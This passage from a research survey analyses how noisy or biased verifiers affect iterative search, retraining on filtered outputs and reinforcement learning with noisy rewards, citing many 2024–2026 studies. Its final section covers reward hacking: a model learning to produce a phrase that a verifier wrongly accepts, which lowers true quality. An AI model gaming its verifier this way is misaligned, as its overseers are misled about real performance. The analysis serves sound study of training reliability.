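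For other distributions of quality, Li weights each version's long-run frequency under editing without selection by e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the version's true quality. A similar formula in physics gives the probability of a state with a given energy, with β as the inverse of temperature. A noisier verifier lowers β, which is like raising the temperature, so the loop spends more time on poor versions. When the noise comes from scoring both versions on the same *m* randomly drawn tasks, β is about 1.596√*m*/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single task, so using four times as many tasks doubles β.

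The result depends on three main assumptions:

- Edits are reversible. In a long walk without selection, the generator turns version A into version B as often as it turns B into A.
- Edits are small. In Li's simulations, edits that kept only half of a version's distance from the average raised the lead over μ₀ by up to 18% compared with the formula.
- The noise is symmetric, and the loop draws it afresh at each comparison. For one particular noise distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the weighting is exact even with large edits.

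Nobody knows whether edits by language models are reversible. And the proof shows only that a loop already at this balance stays there on average, not that a loop will reach it from any starting point.

### How well the formula predicted real loops

Li tested the formula in five experiments with hypotheses fixed in advance. In the main ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited short programs for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. The three instructions asked for an improved or alternative version, a small change, and a substantially different program. A seventh setting used a program that plans a travelling salesman's route. True quality was the average score on 200 problem instances, and the verifier drew 1, 4, 16 or 64 of them at each comparison.

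Before each search, Li ran the model 24 times, letting it edit for 100 rounds without selection each time. Li used these runs to estimate quality under unselected editing, then calculated the resting level from that estimate and recorded it before running the loops for 150 rounds.

The level the loops reached rose with the number of instances in six of the seven settings. This only weakly supports the formula, because any theory in which a less noisy verifier selects better would predict the same. The predicted values were wrong in both directions. When the model edited the current program, all 16 combinations of setting and sample size ended below the prediction, and the loops achieved 62 to 88% of the predicted gain over unselected editing. When the model wrote a new program each time, seven of eight combinations ended above the prediction, and average gains were 109 to 119% of those predicted.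 On the route-planning task, results varied too much between runs to test the formula.

The loop fell further short when a program's quality correlated more strongly with the quality of its edited versions. A test on two new settings confirmed the direction of this relationship, but the size of the effect did not hold up once Li accounted for proposals shared between runs.

Slow progress could explain a shortfall after 150 rounds, so Li also started loops from a very good program. If the formula were right, these loops would have come down to the predicted level and stayed there. Under the small-change instruction, all four combinations that Li continued to 300 rounds fell below that level. With Haiku and four instances per comparison, the loop that started high ended at 0.9505 and the loops that started low ended at 0.9509, against a prediction of 0.9531.

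How a good starting program was found may also matter. Li started loops from twelve programs of nearly equal quality, six selected by earlier searches and six that unselected walks had happened to visit. After 300 rounds, the loops that started from selected programs averaged 0.9525, and the others averaged 0.9535, exactly the predicted value. The difference only just met the criterion set in advance, and usually failed it when Li left out any one program. If the difference is real, the loops had not yet reached a common level, so a score that has stopped rising does not show that a loop is at its resting level.

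The last test used prompts for a letter-counting task. With four questions per comparison, the formula predicted accuracies of 47% and 67% for two kinds of edit, but the loops reached 76% and 78%. The relation with parent–child correlation was also reversed, as the loop using the kind of edit with the higher correlation exceeded its prediction by more. Li suspects that the unselected walks were too short. In one setting their quality was still changing, and no prompt in the sample used for the prediction scored above 73%. The formula cannot predict an accuracy higher than that of the best prompt in its sample. Li also scored each prompt only once per question, so some of the measured gain may have been luck.

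On this evidence, the formula can help identify which changes should raise a loop's level, but it can't reliably predict the level itself. Using the formula requires unselected walks that are long enough to stop drifting.

### Storing the current version's score

When a loop stores the current version's score, the score a new version must beat can only rise. This adds to the winner's curse that Hu and Tang measured, so the loop may settle at a different point than it would if it rescored the current version at each step.

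Li simulated both kinds of loop, along with best-of-*N*, which draws *N* fresh samples, scores each once and returns the highest-scoring one. The table converts the results to the scale of the example above, with μ₀ = 50 and σ₀ = 3, and compares the three methods at equal numbers of evaluations. Fresh scoring needs two evaluations per round, and the other methods need one per proposal.

| Verifier noise (σ) | Evaluations | Best-of-*N* | Stored score | Fresh scores |
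|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 512 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 58.1 | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| 1 | 32 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 512 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 60.8 | 77.5 | 61.1 |
| 1 | 32,768 | 61.8 | 81.2 | 60.9 |

With stored scores, true quality keeps rising in this simulation, but the scores become less accurate. At a verifier noise of 3, the stored score is 5.9 points too high after 32 evaluations and 10.9 points too high after 8,192.

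In an exploratory run with real edits to bin-packing programs, storing scores gave no such advantage within 400 evaluations. With one instance per evaluation, the stored score ended up 0.015 too high, three times the gain in true quality from using 64 instances instead of one. In the second half of the run, loops with stored scores accepted 0 to 1.5 new versions on average, compared with 5.5 to 13 for loops with fresh scores.

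The two loops also differ in how precisely they compare versions. Fresh scoring tests both versions on the same instances, so an unusually hard sample affects them equally. A stored score comes from a different sample, which nearly doubled the error on a measured change in Li's data. When Li gave the stored-score loop in the simulation correspondingly noisier scores, its advantage disappeared for roughly the first 500 evaluations in most cases. Fresh, paired scores are therefore the better choice for a small budget. With a larger budget, storing scores may do better, but the final version then needs a separate test to measure its quality.

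### When independent samples beat iteration

The breeder's equation gives the expected quality of the best of *N* fresh samples. If fresh samples have the same average and spread as the unselected walk, this is μ₀ + κ_*N* σ₀²/√(σ₀² + σ²). κ_*N* grows without limit, though very slowly, so best-of-*N* eventually overtakes any loop with a fixed resting level. This happens at *N* = 12 in the starting case but takes many thousands of samples when σ = 1, as the table shows.

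Iteration has a clear advantage when repeated editing leads to better versions than starting afresh. If editing without selection averages 60 points and fresh samples average 50, the loop in the starting case settles at 63.4, and best-of-*N* would need billions of samples to match it. These calculations assume that scores have no upper limit. If they do have one, best-of-*N* may never overtake the loop.

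Li's bin-packing results fit this reasoning. With the neutral instruction, iteration beat the best of 300 fresh edits of the starting program at every sample size. With the instruction to write something substantially different, the fresh edits did better every time, because each round of iteration was nearly a fresh start. On the route-planning task, repeated editing without selection lowered quality from 1 to an average of 0.85, and fresh edits beat iteration at every sample size except the largest.

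Search methods that run the same number of evaluations can use very different numbers of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three program-search methods on five tasks. One proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the prompt included the current program and some earlier ones, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000.

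With equal token budgets, iterative search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It won by 23 to 28% in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues conclude that editing a good program keeps producing gains on this task, while a fresh sample is almost as good on the others. Iterative search was still improving when the comparison ended, so its lead might have grown with a larger budget.

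Restarting the search is a compromise between the two approaches. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found that longer runs stopped improving results before the budget ran out, and that the best method depended on the number of restarts. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve was the best method for a single run, but EvoX was best when the researchers took the best result of forty runs.

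### Retraining on filtered outputs

A loop can also retrain the model on whichever of its outputs the verifier accepts. Without a verifier, each new model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's outputs, and the errors accumulate, causing a decline called *model collapse*. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves for a class of statistical models that retraining only on unfiltered outputs cannot reduce the expected error below that of the first model, though larger samples can bring it arbitrarily close. Any improvement therefore has to come from the verifier or from new data.

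An early analysis of how good the verifier must be is Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They consider a single round in which a generator labels examples with one of two classes, a verifier filters the labels, and a simple classifier learns from the rest. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of the correct labels and *f* of the wrong ones, training succeeds when

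*p* < 1 / (1 + *f*/*t*).

If most of the accepted labels are correct, a classifier trained on unlimited data becomes perfect, because random mistakes average out. If most are wrong, it learns the opposite of the truth. When the verifier accepts correct labels with probability *t* = 0.9 and wrong labels with probability *f* = 0.3, the generator can be wrong up to 75% of the time. Without a verifier, the limit is 50%.

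Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, then trained new models on its predictions. Even with ten million unfiltered predictions, 50 times the original training set, a new model was worse than the generator. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. A verifier that accepted all the correct predictions and about 54% of the wrong ones was just good enough for the new model to beat the generator. Because the generator was right only about 20% of the time, the formula would have required the verifier to accept less than 25% of the wrong predictions. The experiment supports the idea that an imperfect filter can be good enough, but not the formula's exact threshold.

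A verifier's ability at the task was a poor predictor of how well it filtered. When Feng and colleagues used Llama-3 to filter news summaries written by Llama-2, the results were about as good as those from random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

### Why the verifier's bias fixes the end point

In Feng and colleagues' model, the verifier's mistakes are random for a given class. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how a verifier's systematic error affects many rounds of retraining. Their model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from several features using one coefficient per feature. The verifier has its own estimate of the true coefficients, called its *centre*, and accepts an output if it is close enough to the centre's prediction. The verifier's bias is the distance between its centre and the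 true coefficients.

After one round, the model's expected squared error has three parts. The first is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of accepted outputs grows. The second is the original model's random error, which is smaller than before because the filter removes many of the outputs that are furthest off. The third is new error from the verifier's bias. A round helps if it removes more of the original model's error than the sampling noise and the bias add.

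Later rounds keep pulling the model towards the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted outputs keeps growing, the model converges to this centre wherever it started, so the influence of the original data fades. In the long run, retraining helps only if the centre is closer to the truth than the first model was.

In a simplified example with one coefficient, the verifier's centre is 1 unit from the truth, each round removes 20% of the model's distance to that centre, and samples are large enough to ignore sampling noise. The table gives the expected squared error for three starting models, each unbiased but with a different amount of random error.

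| Round | Weak start | Medium start | Strong start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5.80 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first round helps all three models. The weak one improves for nearly the whole run and keeps most of its gain. The medium one ends where it began, and the strong one ends with four times its initial squared error. A verifier that is useful for a weak generator can therefore harm a strong one, and a successful first round does not show that later ones will help. One safeguard is to stop when a held-out score independent of this verifier begins to fall.

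Making a verifier stricter without moving its centre changes only how quickly the model converges. If the centre is wrong, a stricter verifier makes the model converge on the wrong answer sooner. Even an unbiased verifier needs many rounds, because the outputs it accepts in each round still partly reflect the current model's errors.

Yi and colleagues observed the early gains in two experiments beyond regression. In one, they trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. With the best verifier, the generator's score on a standard measure of distance from real images fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality declined sharply. However, the best verifier had been trained on all 60,000 images, so retraining passed on information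 from real data that the generator had never been trained on. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued earlier or even declined.

In the second experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries and retrained on the 12.5% that best matched human-written summaries. Its test score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. The verifier and the test used the same measure of quality, so this experiment could not show whether the model was moving towards a verifier's biases.

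If each round uses the same number of accepted outputs, sampling noise never disappears and the model keeps moving around the verifier's centre. *Spend Wisely* (2025) compared fixed and growing sample sizes in loops that trained on outputs filtered by a reward model. Performance rose and then fell with a fixed size, but generally kept rising with a growing one, although it declined somewhat after very long training.

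### Why retraining needs some generator noise

Progress can be slow even when the verifier is unbiased. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study the same kind of regression with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts answers whose error is within a set tolerance. The generator adds random variation to its predictions, much as a language model does when it samples answers.

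Suppose the right answer is 12, the model predicts 10, and the verifier accepts answers within 0.5 of the truth. If the model's answers vary randomly around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, about 12% pass, and training on these teaches the model to predict a higher number. With a standard deviation of 0.2, almost none pass. The model then trains only on questions it already answers correctly, so it learns little. With a standard deviation of 20, only about 2% of answers pass, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

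Sheen and Zhou prove that when the model updates all its coefficients and the tolerance is small compared with the variation, the share of the original squared error left after a round is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the ratio of tolerance to variation. Halving the tolerance therefore cuts this share by a factor of about 16. Over repeated rounds, the original error shrinks geometrically. If the tolerance is large compared with the variation, this error cannot shrink quickly, even though the verifier makes no mistakes. In their simulations, error was lowest at an intermediate amount of variation.

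A very strict filter can also increase error when training updates only some of the coefficients, as it does in many methods for adapting language models that need little compute. Errors in the fixed coefficients then add noise to the update, and a stricter filter leaves fewer examples to average it out. As the researchers tightened the filter's tolerance, the error first fell and then rose.

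## Random verifier errors in reinforcement learning

Retraining on filtered outputs uses only the answers the verifier accepts, but reinforcement learning also uses the rejected ones, because it compares the answers to a problem with each other. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether random verifier errors only slow this learning or also change its outcome. They find that the direction of learning depends on one number, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

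### From error rates to a learning signal

GRPO weights each answer by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier's errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward equal to the true positive rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. This gap is Youden's index:

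*J* = true positive rate − false positive rate = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0, the same as a coin toss. If *J* is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives *J*/σ.

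Random errors therefore shrink the average update without changing its direction. In Chojecki's inequality, they lower the alignment coefficient ρ but add no bias *b*. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that these errors multiply the average gradient by *J* times the ratio of the error-free σ to the actual σ. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, the factor is *J*.

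A verifier that is good for filtering may be mediocre for training. Filtering depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, but the length of the average Dr. GRPO update depends on their difference, *J*. A verifier that accepts 30% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 30 and a *J* of 0.29. One that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of 3 but a *J* of 0.6, so its average update is about twice as long.

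### Direction and speed

Let *p* be the hit rate on a problem and *q* = 1 − *p* the probability of a wrong answer. Rad and colleagues describe the model's behaviour on the problem by the log-odds of a wrong answer. The average update changes these log-odds in proportion to *pq* · *J*/σ, and a small change in log-odds changes *q* by *pq* times as much. Multiplying the two gives

d*q*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *q*²(1 − *q*)²,

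where *t* is training time and η is the step size. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of all answers, σ is √(*a*(1 − *a*)).

Every other factor on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction of change. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, correct answers die out. The speed depends on the hit rate as well as on *J*. The table compares a perfect verifier with one whose error rates are both 35%, which gives a *J* of 0.3. Speeds and times are scaled so that the first row has a starting speed of 100 and reaches a hit rate of 50% at time 1.

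| Verifier | Starting hit rate | Speed at the start | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| *J* = 0.3 | 10% | 18.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 1% | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| *J* = 0.3 | 1% | 0.2 | 33 | 37 |

A model with a perfect verifier and an initial hit rate of 1% at first learns about five times more slowly than one with the poor verifier and an initial hit rate of 10%. But learning speeds up as the hit rate rises, and with the perfect verifier, the model that started at 1% reaches 50% slightly sooner than the other model and 90% in little more than half the time.

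A weak generator and a poor verifier also make each other's effects worse. At a hit rate of 50%, the poor verifier makes learning 3.3 times slower than a perfect one would. The factor rises to 5.4 at a hit rate of 10% and to 16 at 1%, because nearly all the accepted answers at 1% are false positives, which raise σ without adding signal. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, but with equal error rates this holds only near a hit rate of 50%.

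These figures assume very large groups. At a hit rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and a perfect verifier gives every answer in them a weight of zero. With groups of eight, the model with the perfect verifier starts about 18 times more slowly than the model with the poor verifier, rather than five times. It takes nearly twice as long as the other model to reach 50%, and about the same time to reach 90%.

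The equation also describes only the average update, not how much updates vary around it. When an update is mostly noise, the gain at the best step size is proportional to the square of the useful part. Near a hit rate of 50%, halving *J* then requires about four times as many steps, rather than twice as many.

Rad and colleagues extend the equation to problems with several correct and several wrong approaches. The sign of *J* still determines the direction, but learning is slower when the answers are spread over many approaches. When *J* is positive, the correct approach that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct ones. This is one way training can raise the hit rate while reducing the model's variety.

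### Why training cannot escape a zero hit rate

When the hit rate is zero, the right-hand side of the equation is zero for every *J* and every step size. The model never samples a correct answer, so the update has no correct answer to make more likely. A noisy verifier accepts a few wrong answers, so the update randomly favours some wrong answers over others. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen solutions the model already produces but cannot reliably add new ones.

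A very low hit rate is nearly as bad. With groups of ordinary size, learning speed at hit rates near zero is proportional to the square of the hit rate, so a hit rate ten times lower makes early learning a hundred times slower. A better verifier cannot help much, because *J* cannot exceed 1.

But the equation treats each problem separately. In a real model, all problems share the same weights, so training on easier problems may raise the hit rate on a hard one above zero. This doesn't always work, as Yoshiyama and colleagues found with their practice problems.

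### Experiments with flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem. They ran each program against unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

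| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction changed where the equation predicts, and for positive *J* the gains were roughly proportional to *J*. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training.

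The collapse at a *J* of −0.1 was much faster than the equation predicts. Rad and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because answers grew too long. The training software cut these answers off and gave them a reward of zero, which would have lowered *J* further.

At a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to a result about late training, but under that result learning finishes faster without false negatives, which would make false negatives the more damaging error. The early part of the equation explains the finding better. At a hit rate of 12.8%, a verifier with only false negatives accepts few answers, so σ is small and *J*/σ is large. In very large groups, the model would learn 2.3 times as fast as with only false positives. In groups of eight, this advantage would shrink to about 1.25 times, since most groups would contain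 no accepted answer. Above a hit rate of 50%, false negatives do more damage than false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the grouping of errors matters. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with 16 attempts each, and rewarded each attempt by the share of three unit tests it passed. In the main experiment, each flip reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem. The score is the average reward on 90 validation problems late in training.

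| Groups flipped | *J* | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 89.0% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 35.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the loss at 20% extends to 2.9 points. At 50%, the runs differed widely, but their best scores still averaged about 60%, compared with 49% before training. The verifier still provided some information at 50%, because Plesner and colleagues kept the penalty for answers without a block of code accurate. Some of the improvement in the other runs may therefore also have come from learning the format.

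Errors that affected attempts separately did more harm than errors that affected whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of whole groups, the final score was 88.3%, against 88.4% without noise. The score was 86.3% when they flipped 10% of attempts independently, and 85.2% when they flipped 10% of individual test results. They did only two runs for each of the last two kinds of error, but a second model, GLM4-9B, showed the same pattern.

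All these kinds of noise give the same average reward, so the difference must come from the comparison within the group. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every weight but keeps its size. With 10% of groups flipped, the average weight is 80% of the correct one. Flipping rewards individually can change the order of the answers within a group.

The difference is greatest on problems the model has mastered. If all 16 attempts are correct, flipping the whole group leaves all the rewards equal, so the update is still zero. If each attempt instead has a 10% chance of a flip, at least one flip occurs in 81% of such groups. When only one correct attempt is marked wrong, it gets a weight of −3.87, and training pushes the model away from a good answer.

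Plesner and colleagues also varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, but show that their design cannot separate the effects of the two errors. They applied each error to the whole group, so a false negative alone made every reward 0 and a false positive alone made every reward 1. Either way, the group had no difference in reward to compare. Rad and colleagues' result is therefore the better evidence on which error does more harm.

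Results in mathematics are similar for some models. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO after flipping the rewards for every answer to some of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% flipped, where *J* is zero, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. The equation predicts only slower learning at that noise level, and the cause of the collapse is unknown.

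### Why other studies found large losses

El Mansouri and colleagues applied random flips to each answer separately and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. The table shows some of their results alongside the others for verifiers with a *J* of 0.2 or 0.3.

| Study | Model and task | *J* | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
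| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Python | 0.2 | 89.0% | 80.6% |
| Rad and colleagues (false negatives only) | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.3 | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, school word problems | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |

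The training budget partly explains this. If errors slow learning and every run stops after the same number of steps, a delay looks like a permanent loss in performance. A longer run might close the gap.

A penalty for leaving the starting model can make the loss permanent. Many training programs subtract such a penalty, known as a KL penalty, to stop the model from changing too much. El Mansouri and colleagues analyse an idealized version in which each round finds the best balance between reward and penalty. With a penalty of strength λ, the final odds of a correct answer are

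starting odds × e^(*J*/(λσ)),

with σ taken at the final hit rate. From a starting hit rate of 10% and with λ = 1, a perfect verifier brings the model to 45%. The verifier with two error rates of 35% brings it to 17%, however long training lasts. With λ = 0.1, the two figures are nearly 100% and 98%. A KL penalty can therefore explain a large permanent loss only if it is strong. Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues used no such penalty.

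El Mansouri and colleagues' main runs also lacked clipping, which most versions of GRPO use to limit how far one batch can change each token's probability. Plesner and colleagues, for example, stopped rewarding changes once a token's probability had fallen by 20% or risen by 28%. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a short test, restoring clipping raised El Mansouri and colleagues' noisy baseline by about 6 points. Clipping can limit the damage from a wrong verdict with a large weight, but it does not restore the missing signal.

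Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none in the same study on the same task, so neither the penalty nor clipping explains the difference. The model evidently matters, but neither family consistently loses less. On school word problems, Llama-3.2-1B lost more than Qwen3-0.6B, and a Llama model collapsed in Lv and colleagues' runs. Chance may explain some of these differences, since Gupta and Joshi count the study that compared Qwen3-4B with Llama-3.2-3B among those that rest on too few runs or pairings of models.

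The studies agree better if their claims cover only random errors. The equation need not hold for false positives that a model can learn to trigger or for wrong labels drawn from its own mistakes.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the two error rates, a simple formula gives each answer the right reward on average. The *backward correction* replaces the measured reward *r* with

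(*r* − false positive rate) / *J*.

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

This rescaling has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every weight by 1/*J*. If the same error rates apply to all problems, this is equivalent to taking a longer step with a weaker KL penalty. Adam's own rescaling would also cancel much of the longer step.

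El Mansouri and colleagues nevertheless report sizeable gains with Dr. GRPO. With the error rates above, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0% on school word problems, more than the 65.7% it reached without noise. They suggest that the correction also helps the model generalize. Alternatively, a longer step or a weaker penalty may have helped the noise-free run as well.

They also tried the method with two real reward models, after estimating the error rates on a fifth of the training problems. Gains with Dr. GRPO ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points. With GRPO, the full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B by about 2.7 points with either reward model. A version without the adjusted standard deviation scored 3.7 points below uncorrected training with one reward model and 0.8 points above it with the other. By their algebra, that version gives the same weights as no correction, so the 3.7-point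 difference is probably chance variation between runs, and it is larger than the 2.7-point gain from the full correction.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a *forward correction* that needs only the false negative rate, *n*. It weights accepted answers by *n* and rejected ones by *n* − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −*J*, so the average update points along the true gradient.

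When errors are random, the uncorrected update already points in that direction, because the new weights are the measured rewards minus a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change the average update. The practical difference is that GRPO makes no update from a group in which the verifier rejects every answer, whereas the forward correction makes all of those answers less likely.

In Cai and colleagues' tests with real verifiers, a rule-based checker gave the rewards, and a small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected answers to estimate *n*. Across four models, the correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with using the checker alone. Rechecking rejected answers without the correction helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy.

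The gains were much larger in a test where the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, although *J* was positive for every format. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. Errors that depend on answer format are systematic, so a positive *J* within each format does not guarantee progress. Rescaling by a constant cannot explain the 14-point difference between corrected and uncorrected training. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's usual normalization, which may account for much of the gain.

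When Cai and colleagues overestimated the rates, the forward correction hardly changed, but the backward correction got worse because dividing by too small a *J* magnifies the noise.

### Random rewards that improved models

A verifier that ignores the answer has a *J* of 0, so the equation predicts no progress. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

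*Clipping* may favour tokens that already have a high probability. If an update can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random updates could then strengthen the model's most common behaviours. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such behaviour is reasoning in the form of code, which happens to work well on these problems.

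*Contamination* means that the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random updates might make it easier for the model to recall memorized answers. On a new benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to model strength. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes. The study argues that clipping has too small an effect to provide a useful signal, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

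None of these explanations fully accounts for the results that Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers cannot be the whole explanation. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from soon after it began training on selected, task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

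| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of mistakes that the random rewards reinforced cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues propose that the later version already had abilities it did not reliably use, and that almost any training on the task could bring them out.

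Another experiment replaced the questions with random text. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. The model could not have learned any mathematics from the random text, which supports the idea that training brought out an existing ability.

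However, looking only at the best runs exaggerates the gains. Picking the most accurate of 16 or 32 runs requires a test with correct answers, so the choice adds information that the rewards lack. The average gains, which do not depend on this choice, were much smaller.

The equation covers only what the model learns from differences between correct and wrong answers, so gains from random rewards don't refute it. They do make it harder to tell how much of an improvement came from the verifier, which is why a run with random rewards is needed for comparison. In Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, the run with a *J* of 0 gained 0.6 points and the run with a perfect verifier gained 8.0, so nearly all of the latter's improvement came from the verdicts.

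## Verifier errors that the generator can learn to trigger

Random verifier errors do not change the average direction of training as long as Youden's index is positive, but systematic false positives can, because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

### Why averaging does not remove a repeatable error

Suppose a verifier accepts every answer containing a certain phrase and judges all other answers correctly. A share *w* of answers contain the phrase, and all of them are wrong. The other answers are correct with probability *p*. The measured score is then *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*, while true quality is (1 − *w*)*p*. Training can raise the measured score by making the other answers more accurate, which also raises true quality, or by making the phrase more common, which lowers true quality.

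If plain gradient steps act on the log-odds of *w* and *p*, the log-odds of the phrase rise *w*/*p* times as fast as those of a correct answer. A weak generator is therefore more at risk, because its correct answers are rare competition for the phrase. True quality rises on average only while

*w* < √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is 20%, the limit is 40%. The table shows how alignment, the cosine of the angle between the average update and the true gradient, changes as the phrase spreads.

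| Answers with the phrase | False positive rate | Youden's index | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.44 | −0.18 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.08 | −0.59 |

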